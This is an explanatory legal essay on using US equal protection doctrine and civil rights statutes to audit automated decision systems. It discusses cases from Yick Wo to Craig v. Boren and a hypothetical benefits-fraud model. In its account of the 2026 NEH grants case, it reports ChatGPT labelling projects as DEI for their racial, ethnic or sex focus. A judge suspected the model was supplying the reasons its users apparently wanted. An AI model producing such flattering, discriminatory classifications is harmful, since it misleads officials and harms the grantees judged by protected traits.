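# Equal protection law as a standard for auditing automated decisions

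## What does equal protection require, and how do courts test for it?

Equal protection is the principle in American constitutional law that government must treat people in similar circumstances alike unless it has a good enough reason to treat them differently. It comes from a clause in the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, after the Civil War. Courts have since applied the clause to juries, schools, police departments, licensing boards and welfare offices. Many such bodies now use automated decision systems, which are software that makes or shapes decisions about people. These systems range from scoring formulas to large language models.

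An audit is a structured test of whether an automated decision system treats demographic groups unequally, run before or during the system's use. It can measure differences between groups, but someone still has to decide which comparison is right and when a difference amounts to discrimination. Judges have faced the same questions about human decision-makers for 150 years, often with percentages in the record. Their answers apply only partly to software because the doctrine depends largely on human purpose, which a model may not have, and on group membership, which an auditor often has to guess.

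### The clause and the federal government

The Equal Protection Clause bars a state from denying "to any person within its jurisdiction the equal protection of the laws." It applies only to conduct attributable to government, which lawyers call "state action." This includes the actions of a city board or police department as well as the laws a legislature enacts.

The Equal Protection Clause mentions only the states. The Fifth Amendment, which binds the federal government, guarantees due process but has no equality clause. In *Bolling v. Sharpe* (1954), the Supreme Court held that this due process guarantee includes an equal protection component, since it would be "unthinkable" for the Constitution to put a lesser duty on the federal government than on the states. Courts now treat the two guarantees the same way. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*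 (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon treated Fourteenth Amendment precedents as controlling in a suit against federal officials. Federal precedents also apply to the states, so a case about the police force of Washington, D.C., a federal district, can govern what a state agency may do.

### Three routes to a violation

Nearly every law sorts people somehow, by income or age or occupation, and the clause leaves most of that sorting alone. McMahon, a federal trial judge in New York, listed three ways in which government does violate it:

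1. Explicit classification: government expressly sorts people by race.
2. Unequal application: officials take a facially neutral rule, one that mentions no protected trait, and apply it in an intentionally discriminatory way.
3. Discriminatory purpose: government adopts a neutral rule for a discriminatory purpose, and the rule has a disparate effect on the group.

A protected trait is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law restricts as a basis for discrimination. People who share a protected trait form a protected class.

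The dispute before McMahon involved explicit classification, some of it done by ChatGPT. In April 2025, officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) brought about the termination of more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million. Justin Fox, one of the officials, searched the grant descriptions for terms including "Tribal," "Immigrant" and "Gay." He also had ChatGPT identify grants that involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and give a short reason for each. ChatGPT classified a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an episode of anti-Black violence during Reconstruction, as DEI because its subject had "significantly impacted Black civil rights." Fox testified that he agreed because the film focused on a single race.

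McMahon held that both the search terms and ChatGPT's reasons, which Fox had endorsed and adopted, were explicit classifications. Fox had not told ChatGPT to avoid relying on protected traits, and in hundreds of instances the stated reason for the label was simply that a project concerned a particular race, sex or religion. This is one trial court's ruling, and it goes somewhat beyond the usual case because the officials sorted projects by the people they were about, rather than applicants by their own race. But it is direct authority for treating a model's output as the government's own criterion once officials act on it.

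### Levels of scrutiny

An explicit classification can survive an equal protection challenge. The court asks what the government was trying to achieve and how well the classification serves that goal. The trait involved determines how strictly the court examines both questions, and lawyers call these degrees of strictness levels of scrutiny.

| Level | Usual trigger | The government's goal must be | The rule must be |
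|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Race, ethnicity, national origin, religion | Compelling | Narrowly tailored to the goal |
| Intermediate | Sex | Important | Substantially related to the goal |
| Rational basis | Most other distinctions | Legitimate | Rationally related to the goal |

Courts have not fully settled which traits call for heightened scrutiny. The federal appeals court that covers New York, for example, applies it to classifications by sexual orientation. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, lists four criteria that the Supreme Court has used to decide which traits qualify: a history of discrimination, political powerlessness, the trait's irrelevance to what a person can contribute, and immutability.

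Courts apply strict scrutiny to all racial classifications, even well-intentioned ones, on the theory that only a demanding test will "smoke out" the illegitimate ones. Ordinary distinctions get rational-basis review, under which the government usually wins, so much litigation is about which level applies. In the grants case, the government argued for rational-basis review, claiming that it had not used protected traits to choose which grants to terminate. McMahon found that the evidence flatly contradicted this, and added that the terminations would fail even rational-basis review because race and religion are not measures of merit or waste.

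A challenger to a facially neutral rule has no classification to point to, so they must show another kind of discrimination to get past rational-basis review. Three Supreme Court decisions set out how they can do this.

### Laundry permits: a neutral rule and an unequal hand

San Francisco ordinances of 1880 required anyone who ran a laundry in a wooden building to get the consent of the city's board of supervisors, but exempted laundries in brick or stone buildings. The ordinances did not mention race or nationality. The city then had about 320 laundries. About 310 of them were in wooden buildings, and Chinese nationals ran about 240 of the 320.

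Yick Wo had run a laundry in the same building for 22 years. According to the record in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the fire wardens had inspected his stoves and found them safe, and the health officer had approved his drains. The board still refused him consent. It also refused 200 other Chinese applicants, but granted every non-Chinese applicant's petition except Mrs. Mary Meagles's. Yick Wo kept working. A police court fined him $10, and he went to jail when he did not pay.

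The Supreme Court ordered his release. It first held that he could invoke the clause whatever his nationality, because it protects all persons, not only citizens. It then found the pattern of permits enough to decide the case, without relying on what the supervisors had intended when they wrote the ordinances. Even if a law is "fair on its face," officials violate the clause if they apply it "with an evil eye and an unequal hand." Justice Stanley Matthews noted that the petitioners had met every requirement for fire safety and public health, that some eighty non-Chinese owners were doing the same business under similar conditions, and that the city had offered no reason for the difference. He concluded that the only reason was hostility to the petitioners' race and nationality.

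The American Institute in Taiwan, introducing Matthews's opinion in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins*, describes the case as the first in which the Court inferred discrimination from data about a law's application. In that sense, it is the early case that most resembles an audit. The counts are striking, but they are persuasive because the two groups of laundries were alike in every respect the city could properly consider. If the Chinese laundries had failed their fire inspections, the same counts would have been much weaker evidence of discrimination. One can infer from the opinion that auditors also need to check whether the groups they compare are alike in the relevant respects.

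### The police test: why effect alone is not enough

Disparities are rarely as extreme as San Francisco's. Around 1970, applicants to the Washington, D.C., police had to score at least 40 out of 80 on Test 21, a test of vocabulary, reading and comprehension. The federal Civil Service Commission had developed it for general use in the federal service. Among applicants tested in the District from 1968 through 1971, 57% of Black applicants and 13% of white applicants failed, according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Davis v. Washington* (1975).

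Two rejected Black applicants challenged the test without alleging that anyone had meant to exclude them. The appeals court ruled for them, holding that a failure rate four times as high was a constitutional violation in itself unless the city could prove that the test measured job performance.

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), seven U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected that rule, and the two dissenters did not address the constitutional question. Justice Byron White's opinion began with the jury cases, in which the Court had never held that a jury violated the clause merely because it did not reflect the makeup of the community; a challenger had to show purposeful exclusion. In the school cases, the Court had likewise distinguished segregation that officials intended from segregation that existed without that intent.

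White then considered how Test 21 treated each applicant. It measured the same verbal skill in everyone. A white applicant who failed could hardly complain of unequal treatment compared with those who passed, and White thought a Black applicant who failed was in the same position, because the failures of other Black applicants did not change how the test had treated that person. This argument is hard to fault if the clause protects individuals from being judged by their race. But if the clause protects groups from rules that keep them down, the argument leaves out the main fact, that the burden fell so heavily on Black applicants.

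White also worried about how far the appeals court's rule would reach. Poverty and race overlap, so many laws burden the average Black citizen more than the affluent white one. If every such effect required a compelling justification, courts might have to strike down "a whole range of tax, welfare, public service, regulatory, and licensing statutes." A law review article that White cited added bail schedules, utility rates and bridge tolls to the list. White thought any extension of an effects test should come from legislatures.

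White acknowledged that several federal appeals courts had accepted proof of racial effect without proof of purpose, in cases about public jobs, zoning, public housing and town services, and the Supreme Court disapproved those rulings to that extent. But White also wrote that disproportionate impact is "not irrelevant," and that a court may infer purpose from all the facts, including the fact that a law weighs more heavily on one race. In this case, the other facts pointed away from a discriminatory purpose. Since August 1969, 44% of new recruits had been Black, the department had actively sought Black officers, and scores on Test 21 were related to success in police training. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result, cautioned that the line between purpose and effect is less clear than the majority opinion might suggest. He thought that when a disproportion is as dramatic as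 the one in *Yick Wo*, it hardly matters whether a court calls it purpose or effect.

### The veterans' preference: "because of," not "in spite of"

*Davis* made purpose the test but did not precisely define purpose. An official can know that a rule will hurt one group and still adopt it for some other reason.

Helen Feeney had that kind of dispute with Massachusetts. She did well on several civil service examinations during her 12 years as a state employee. In 1971 she earned the second-highest score for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners, but the state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans. State law gave veterans a lifetime preference that placed any veteran who passed an examination above every nonveteran, whatever their scores. The rule covered about 60% of public jobs in the state. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, partly because federal rules had restricted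 women's enlistment and largely because the draft had never applied to women.

In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), seven U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld a state law that gave veterans preference for civil service jobs. They first asked whether "veteran" was a disguised way of saying "man." They concluded that it was not, because the law also disadvantaged many men. Justice Stevens's concurrence put the number of people disadvantaged at 1,867,000 men and 2,954,000 women, which means nearly two in five were men.

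The Court next asked whether the harm to women reflected a discriminatory purpose. The legislature must have known that most veterans were men, and the Court said it would be "disingenuous" to call the consequences unforeseeable. But the clause guarantees "equal laws, not equal results," and knowledge was not enough. A decision-maker has a discriminatory purpose only if it adopted or kept a rule at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. When that harm is inevitable, a court may draw a strong inference that the decision-maker wanted it, but an inference is "a working tool, not a synonym for proof." The statute had always covered any "person" who served, and this history was evidence against a discriminatory purpose.

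Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, thought this was too lenient toward the state. A legislature that wants to help one group may also want to hold another back, and judges can rarely tell which motive was stronger. Marshall argued that when the foreseeable effect is so one-sided, the state should have to prove that sex played no part. He pointed out that most states gave veterans extra points or broke ties in their favor, which left women a chance. Massachusetts had also long exempted jobs "especially calling for women" from the preference, so women filled the low-grade clerical posts and men the better-paid ones.

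The majority's definition remains the law. Under it, a deployer, the organization that uses a system to decide about people, can see a gap between groups in an audit report and keep the system without acquiring a discriminatory purpose. The Harvard Law Review's *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025) concludes that an employee who notices that a hiring tool selects more men does not thereby turn accidental bias into intentional discrimination under the Constitution.

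### What civil rights statutes add

Congress has gone further than the Constitution in some fields. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids both private and government employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It allows two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait, which is close to the constitutional idea of discrimination. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms a group without justification, even if the employer didn't intend the harm.

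The disparate-impact claim goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The Duke Power Company had kept its most desirable jobs for white workers, and then required applicants for those jobs to have educational credentials and high scores on intelligence tests. Few Black workers qualified. The Supreme Court held that Title VII prohibits a practice that excludes Black workers if the employer cannot show that the practice is related to job performance.

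*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* sets out the steps of a disparate impact claim as it works today. The employee must first show that a practice disproportionately harms a protected class. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer that shows this can still lose if it refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another rule or model that serves the same legitimate goals with a smaller gap between groups.

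Under the Constitution, the gap of 57% against 13% on Test 21 is therefore evidence about purpose, but the challenger still has to prove that purpose. Title VII instead requires the employer to justify a test that produces a gap of that kind. White described the statutory review as "more probing" and less deferential to administrators, and declined to read it into the Constitution for that reason.

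The justices in *Davis* also disagreed about what counts as a justification. The majority thought Test 21 was sufficiently justified, under standards like those of Title VII, because it predicted scores in police training. Brennan objected that the training examinations were also written tests, so the correlation might show only that people with good verbal skills do well on both. The validation study had found a link between Test 21 and job performance for white officers but no similar link for Black officers. Similarly, a developer who validates a fraud model against past investigations might learn only that it predicts whom investigators used to suspect.

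Statutes of this kind apply sector by sector. The table in *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* lists separate acts for housing and credit, and Title VI of the 1964 act, which covers discrimination based on race, color and national origin in any organization that receives federal funding. Title VII does not help people applying for public benefits, because they are not seeking a job. To bring a disparate-impact claim, they would need another statute that allows one.

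### An example: a model that flags benefit applications

Suppose a state agency uses a model to screen public benefits applications and flag some for fraud investigation. The model screens 8,000 applications from racial group A and 2,000 from racial group B. It flags 400 of group A's applications (5%) and 200 of group B's (10%). Group B files one-fifth of the applications but receives one-third of the flags. The Equal Protection Clause applies because the agency is part of the state. What follows is an inference from the cases above.

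To show an explicit classification, a challenger would have to prove that the model, or the people running it, sorted applicants by race. For example, race might be among the model's inputs, or the agency might have set a lower threshold for flagging group B. A language model's written reason for a flag might be the applicant's race, and staff might have acted on that reason, much as Fox did. Strict scrutiny would apply even if the model flagged 5% of each group, and the agency would have to defend its use of race whatever its motive.

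A claim of unequal application would examine how officials use a neutral model. For example, caseworkers might dismiss flags for applicants in group A but pursue applicants in group B whose files look the same, or the agency might use the model only in offices that serve mostly group B. The applicants would have to be comparable, as the wooden laundries that had passed inspection were in *Yick Wo*, and the difference in treatment would have to lack a lawful explanation. The rates of 5% and 10% are not enough, because they don't show whether the flagged applicants in B resembled the unflagged applicants in A. A fixed scoring formula gives identical files identical scores, so evidence like that in *Yick Wo* is more likely to come from how people use the model than from the formula itself.

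The model might use postcode but not race as an input, with postcode serving as a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected trait. The difference in flag rates would show a disparate effect. To prove discriminatory purpose, the challenger would also need to show that someone with authority chose or kept the model at least partly because it would flag more of group B. A memo recommending postcode for that reason would be evidence of such a purpose. Under *Feeney*, an official who saw the gap but kept the model because it finds fraud would have acted in spite of the gap, which does not establish discriminatory purpose.

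If the challenger can prove none of this, rational-basis review applies, and the agency will very probably win. Catching fraud is a legitimate goal, and the model needs only a rational connection to it. Under a statute with a disparate-impact rule, the same gap, if large enough to count as proof, would require the agency to justify the model. The challenger could then respond by proposing a different model that catches as much fraud but flags fewer people in group B.

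## Which automated decisions does the Constitution reach?

The Equal Protection Clause applied to the benefits agency in the example because the agency is part of a state. Suppose instead that a private bank used similar software to screen loan applications and flagged 5% of group A and 10% of group B. The clause would not apply, even if the bank intended to discriminate. A rejected borrower would have to rely on a statute.

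### Why the clause stops at private companies

The Fourteenth Amendment restricts what a "State" may do. In the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883), the Supreme Court took that word literally and struck down a federal law against racial discrimination by private inns, theaters and railroads. The Equal Protection Clause does not reach private discrimination, though legislatures can forbid it under other powers, as Congress did in 1964.

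Whether the Equal Protection Clause applies to an automated decision therefore depends on who deploys the software. A public university that ranks applicants with a purchased model must comply with the clause, while a private university using the same model normally need not. The same distinction separates a city hiring police officers from a security company hiring guards.

The exceptions are narrow. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a private nonprofit ran New York's public access television channels in Manhattan, a job the city had given it. It suspended two producers after they made a film critical of it, and they sued for violation of their free speech rights. Five of the nine justices held that the nonprofit was not a state actor, meaning a private body that the Constitution binds as if it were government. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion gave three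 examples of when a private body does become one:

- It performs a function that government has traditionally and exclusively performed.
- Government compels it to take the particular action.
- Government acts jointly with it.

Very few functions meet the first description. Running elections does, but supplying electricity and operating nursing homes do not. A company also does not become a state actor merely because government licenses, funds, regulates or hires it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the city had a duty to provide the channels and had handed that duty to the nonprofit, which should therefore face the same limits as the city. Under her view, the Constitution would bind many more contractors.

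### When a vendor counts as the state

Agencies often buy their models. If the benefits agency bought its fraud model from a software company, the agency would still be responsible for the decisions it made with the model. It is less clear whether applicants could also bring a constitutional claim against the company, which may be the only party that knows how the model works or can change it.

In *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019), Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and law professor Jason Schultz found that state governments challenged over systems they had bought often said they could not understand or repair them. The vendor, meanwhile, points out that it is a private company, so the person who lost their benefits has nobody to hold responsible. Crawford and Schultz argue that courts should treat developers as state actors when their systems directly influence government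 decisions.

*Halleck* concerned a television operator, so applying it to a software vendor is an inference. The public-function argument looks weak because banks and insurers also screen for fraud, so government has never performed that function exclusively. The Supreme Court also rejected a similar argument in *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. v. Sullivan* (1999). Pennsylvania law let private insurers withhold payment for an injured worker's disputed medical treatment while a reviewer decided whether it was necessary. The Court held that an insurer's decision to withhold payment was not state action, even though state law authorized it.

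Compulsion might cover a vendor that built the disputed feature because the agency's contract required it, although the agency would then seem the more natural defendant. Joint action is the most promising route. It might apply if the vendor's staff choose the flagging threshold with agency officials, retrain the model on the agency's files and decide which flags reach an investigator. A vendor that sold a finished product and had no part in its use would look much more like an ordinary contractor. An auditor should therefore ask who sets the threshold and who can change it, as well as who wrote the code.

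### The statutes that bind private deployers

Private deployers still have to comply with civil rights statutes. The main federal ones, listed below, differ in the decisions they cover and the kind of discrimination they forbid.

| Statute | What it covers | Intentional discrimination | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Employment | Yes | Yes |
| Fair Housing Act | Selling, renting and financing homes | Yes | Yes, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 |
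| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Consumer and business credit | Yes | Long recognized in federal regulations, but never settled by the Supreme Court |
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Programs that receive federal money | Yes | Historically through agency regulations, which private plaintiffs cannot enforce |
| Section 1981 of the Civil Rights Act of 1866 | Making and enforcing contracts, including job contracts | Yes, for race | No |

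The last column shows how far each law has reached. Federal enforcement has since declined, beginning with an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. States also have laws, including a Texas statute that forbids building or using AI systems with intent to discriminate.

The rejected borrower could sue the bank under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and, if the loan was for a home, under the Fair Housing Act. Section 1981 would help only if the borrower could prove they would have received the loan but for their race. Some civil rights statutes also bind public bodies. If the benefits agency takes federal money, for example, it must comply with Title VI as well as the Equal Protection Clause.

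### How officials screened humanities grants with ChatGPT

A government body remains subject to the Constitution when it hands part of a decision to a commercial product. The humanities grants case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, is a detailed example. It concerned cancelled grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct the cancellation process.

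On January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to end grants related to DEI as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as having a high, medium, low or not applicable connection to DEI and related subjects. On March 12, Fox and a DOGE colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither man had worked in government before or had any experience judging humanities projects.

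Fox had already begun his keyword searches. He sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants," labels he later admitted were subjective. The "Detection Codes" tab of his spreadsheet listed his search terms, which included "Indigenous," "BIPOC" (Black, Indigenous and people of color), "Homosexual," "Equality" and "Melting Pot." He ran no matching searches for "white," "Caucasian" or "heterosexual," according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case summary by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group.

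Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated "not applicable." For each one, he gave ChatGPT the short description from the agency's spreadsheet and a standard prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He instructed it to answer in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation.

The words "at all" set a very low bar. Fox did not define DEI and acknowledged that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The prompt did not mention a project's scholarly merit, and the short descriptions would have given ChatGPT little basis for judging it. Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications either.

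Many of the answers made little sense. ChatGPT linked DEI to a whaling museum's new exhibit, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws and old radio recordings of the Boston Pops. Other answers relied on little besides a protected trait. ChatGPT labeled one project DEI because it concerned "the history and experiences of a Black community," and an edition of Harriet Beecher Stowe's religious writings because it focused on "women and female religious experience."

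McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. She cited no test of this, but an auditor could run one by submitting the same descriptions with a neutrally worded prompt and comparing the answers.

### What review there was

Fox copied ChatGPT's reasons word for word into the spreadsheets he used to prepare the cancellation list. He called the answers an "intermediary step," but neither he nor the government's lawyers identified any case where he had read a reason, disagreed with it and left the grant off the list.

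McDonald was the official with legal authority over the grants, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had produced the reasons. When lawyers later showed him examples, he agreed under oath that some were irrational or irrelevant. He did not think that either the Colfax Massacre documentary or a project to digitize African American newspapers from California was DEI.

McDonald made a limited attempt to intervene on April 1, 2025, when he wrote to Fox that grants should continue where the stated reason showed no DEI component. In the same email he conceded that "it's your decision." Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and DOGE sent the termination notices under McDonald's name.

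The cancellation lists included about 1,477 grants, and officials had marked 1,057 of them as DEI. Officials spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

### The government's defense

The government did not deny that it had cancelled grants for their perceived connection to DEI. It argued that this was a lawful policy choice, not a classification by race or sex. A new administration had won an election and wanted to spend less and end what it saw as preferential treatment. The government quoted precedent that courts applying rational-basis review may not judge the "wisdom, fairness, or logic" of such choices. It also relied on Justice William Rehnquist's view, in a separate opinion from 1983, that a change of administration is a reasonable ground for an agency to reconsider its programs.

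This argument has some merit, because an official can oppose the ideas and practices labelled "DEI" without wanting to treat anyone worse because of their race. McMahon accepted that an administration may, within the law, set new priorities for future grants. The government's description would have been much easier to defend if Fox had defined DEI as, say, race-based hiring preferences and cancelled only grants that paid for them.

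The government also tried to distance itself from ChatGPT, saying that Fox had used the tool only to identify how a grant might relate to DEI and to "inform" the stated reasons. McMahon took this to suggest that any improper classification came from ChatGPT.

### How the court answered

McMahon found that hundreds of ChatGPT's reasons referred only to the people a project was about. They should have referred to something else if DEI had been a category separate from race and sex. When a lawyer asked Fox how he had decided what counted as a minority, he said he looked for a focus on "any ethnicity, culture, gender."

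Two projects about veterans made the point especially clearly. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans because it would recognize the contributions of "Chinese American veterans." It answered "No" for a project that brought together veterans and other residents of West Texas to discuss literature about war, because that project "focuses on veterans." McMahon concluded that the difference was the veterans' ethnicity. The comparison resembles a paired test, in which an auditor submits two cases that differ only in a signal of group membership, but these projects also differed in other ways. Resubmitting the first description without the words "Chinese American" would have provided stronger evidence.

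McMahon rejected the attempt to separate the officials from the chatbot. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers, so ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument." She compared the argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations and blames the AI that wrote it. She held that AI-generated classifications are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" once the government adopts them in its official actions.

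This reasoning avoids the difficult technical question of whether a model's stated reason is the real cause of its answer, which is not always the case. Fox's prompt made the problem worse by asking for "Yes" or "No" first. Language models produce text in order, so the explanation may have been a justification of an answer already given. McMahon did not need to know what had happened inside the model, because officials had adopted the written reasons as their own. Auditors cannot rely on written reasons in the same way. A reason that mentions race is strong evidence of a problem, but one that leaves race out does not show that race had no effect on the answer.

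McMahon also held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment by penalizing particular viewpoints, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations and ordered it to withdraw the termination notices, but did not order it to pay the grant money immediately.

### How far the ruling reaches

The main limit is that ChatGPT sorted projects rather than people, so a white historian writing about a Black community was at risk of losing a grant, while a Black historian editing George Washington's papers was not. Two precedents McMahon cited, on assigning pupils to schools and on preferences for government contractors, concerned the race of the people the government treated differently. She did not discuss this difference in her equal protection analysis, and an appeals court might decide that the First Amendment fits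 the government's conduct better. The difference would not help the benefits agency, because its model sorts the applicants themselves.

The facts were also unusually bad for the government because the race-based reasons that Fox endorsed were written in his spreadsheets. In the benefits example, a caseworker might see only a score of 83 out of 100 and not know what produced it. McMahon's statement that government is responsible for the classifications it adopts is broad enough to cover that caseworker. But a challenger would still have to show that the score rested on race, and might have no written reason to use as evidence.

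Officials also cancelled roughly 400 grants that they had not marked as DEI, largely because the previous administration had awarded them. A "No" from ChatGPT did not guarantee that a grant would survive. The government could therefore argue that some of the grants marked as DEI would have lost their funding anyway. McMahon's equal protection analysis does not address that argument. The argument would be weaker coming from an agency whose model determines who faces investigation.

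Other courts do not have to follow a district court's decision, and the equal protection ruling is now on appeal. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, is considering whether the cancellations violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. That court could uphold the result on one of the other two grounds without deciding the equal protection question. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) gave May 29, 2026 as the argument date for the plaintiffs' separate appeal about the closing of NEH offices and programs.

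Judges elsewhere may be less receptive to challenges of this kind. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that appeals judges in Chicago seemed skeptical of an Illinois nonprofit's challenge to cuts in its education grants. But that dispute concerned the First Amendment, so their skepticism is weak evidence of how they would rule where a chatbot's stated reason was race.

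### Auditing the whole process

An audit of ChatGPT alone could have missed most of what went wrong at the NEH. The model might have done well on a standard test of racial bias and still produced the same answers, because the prompt was vague, the descriptions were short and nobody corrected the results. One can infer from McMahon's reasoning that auditors should test the process that leads to the decision, including the people in it.

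Suppose the benefits agency uses a language model to label each application "suspicious" or not, with a one-line reason. An auditor should first check whether the prompt defines "suspicious." If it doesn't, the model may flag an application because of a foreign name or a recent move from another country. The auditor should rerun the same applications with a precise definition, such as income that does not match tax records, and see which flags disappear. They should also search the reasons for references to race, national origin and sex, and check any keyword lists that staff use alongside the model.

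Next, the auditor can find out what caseworkers do with the flags. If they received 600 flags and overturned none, the human review is probably a formality, as it was at the NEH. The auditor can test this by slipping in some applications flagged for plainly bad reasons and counting how many the caseworkers reject. The auditor can also ask whether the official who signs the decisions knows that a model is involved and has the power to overrule it. McDonald did not know and, in practice, could not overrule it.

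Testing an automated decision against equal protection law requires records of how it was made. When McMahon first ruled for the plaintiffs, in July 2025, she had no information about ChatGPT. The government had produced 27 documents as its official record of the decision, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI. After she ordered a fuller search that December, the government handed over about 3,700 more. The plaintiffs added their equal protection claims only after receiving those documents.

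Some evidence was gone by then. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* recounts McDonald's testimony that he had set messages on Signal to delete automatically within days. McMahon criticized the officials for not preserving messages but imposed no penalty, partly because the surviving spreadsheets and emails had already proved the plaintiffs' case.

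A deployer should therefore keep the exact prompt, the model's version and settings, the material it received, its full answer, and a record of what the reviewer did with it. The version matters because companies update their models, and the same prompt may produce a different answer six months later. These records can be used against an agency in court, as Fox's spreadsheets were, but they are also an agency's best way to show that its caseworkers read the model's reasons and rejected the bad ones.

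## May a system use race or sex, and is it neutral if they are left out?

An auditor with good records can see which facts about each person a system used. If race or sex is one of them, the system explicitly classifies people by that trait, and a government deployer must justify the classification under whichever level of scrutiny applies. The deployer will usually say that the trait makes predictions more accurate, which may well be true. Courts have been reluctant to accept accuracy alone as a justification, so developers of government risk scores generally leave out race, and some also leave out sex. But a model without those inputs can still treat groups differently, and leaving out race can give extra weight to inputs that stand in for it.

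### Beer and drunk driving

In the early 1970s, Oklahoma let women buy beer containing 3.2% alcohol at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended this as a road safety measure. Its best evidence was that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for driving under the influence of alcohol, compared with 0.18% of women that age.

In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a state law that barred young men from buying beer. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, accepted that road safety was an important goal and was willing to assume that the arrest figures were correct. But he objected to using maleness as a proxy for drunk driving, calling the fit "unduly tenuous." By those figures, police arrested 2% of young men, but the law also stopped the other 98% from buying beer.

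Brennan also doubted the data. Police might arrest a reckless young man but take a young woman in the same condition safely home. A roadside survey in Oklahoma City had found a much smaller difference: 16.5% of male drivers under 20 had drunk alcohol in the previous two hours, compared with 11.4% of female drivers. The law also banned only sales, so a young man could legally drink beer that a woman his age had bought for him.

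Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought the majority should have asked whether drunk driving was sufficiently more common among young men than among young women, not whether most young men did it. Most developers would instinctively agree, because any input that separates higher-risk people from lower-risk ones improves a predictive model, even if the risk is low in both groups.

But Brennan also made an argument that would hold even with perfect data. Studies at the time found that Jews and Italian Catholics had the lowest rates of problem drinking, and that Black teenagers were less likely than other teenagers to drink heavily. If statistics alone were enough, a state could base its alcohol laws on religion and race. Brennan concluded that proving broad social claims with statistics is "in tension with the normative philosophy that underlies the Equal Protection Clause."

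*Craig* did not ban every use of sex, and the state could have won by showing a closer connection between sex and the problem it wanted to solve. In *Orr v. Orr* (1979), however, the Court explained why even a close connection may not be enough. Alabama allowed courts to order husbands, but never wives, to pay alimony. According to a passage reprinted in *Equal Protection*, an online textbook chapter, Alabama's courts already held hearings on each couple's finances, so they had no need to guess from a person's sex who needed support. This suggests that a benefits agency with applicants' wage records would have trouble justifying the use of sex to estimate their income.

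### Women's pensions

Oklahoma's statistics were weak, but nobody disputed the life expectancy figures in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). Women live longer than men on average, so the same monthly pension costs more to provide for the average woman. The department therefore deducted almost 15% more from women's pay than from men's.

The Supreme Court held that the department had violated Title VII. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that the statute protects individuals, and that many women die younger than the average man. Those women had paid extra for years of retirement they would never have. He wrote that even a true generalization about a group is not a sufficient reason to disadvantage a member it does not fit.

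Chief Justice Warren Burger objected that nobody can know how long a particular person will live, so a pension fund has to rely on group averages. This objection is serious and applies to almost every predictive model. Stevens replied that insurance always makes some people subsidize others. Group plans routinely charge fit and unfit employees the same, and few people consider this unfair.

*Manhart* interprets Title VII, which is in one respect stricter than the constitutional test in *Craig*. A government body can try to justify a sex classification under intermediate scrutiny, but Title VII gives employers no comparable general defense.

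Rules like the pension department's still appear in software. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) analyzes 15 civil enforcement actions over algorithms in the United States. In one, a tutoring company settled after a federal agency alleged that its recruiting software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

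### Race as an input

The case for using race is weaker still, because courts apply strict scrutiny to it. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) notes that the Supreme Court has never directly decided whether an accurate statistic could justify treating people differently by race. But the Court came close in *Buck v. Davis* (2017), a death penalty case in which the defendant's own lawyer had introduced evidence that Black people were more likely to be violent. The Court said it would be "patently unconstitutional" for a state to argue that a defendant was dangerous because of his race. The case was about the lawyer's incompetence, so this was not a ruling on risk scores, but it leaves a state very little room to defend using race in them.

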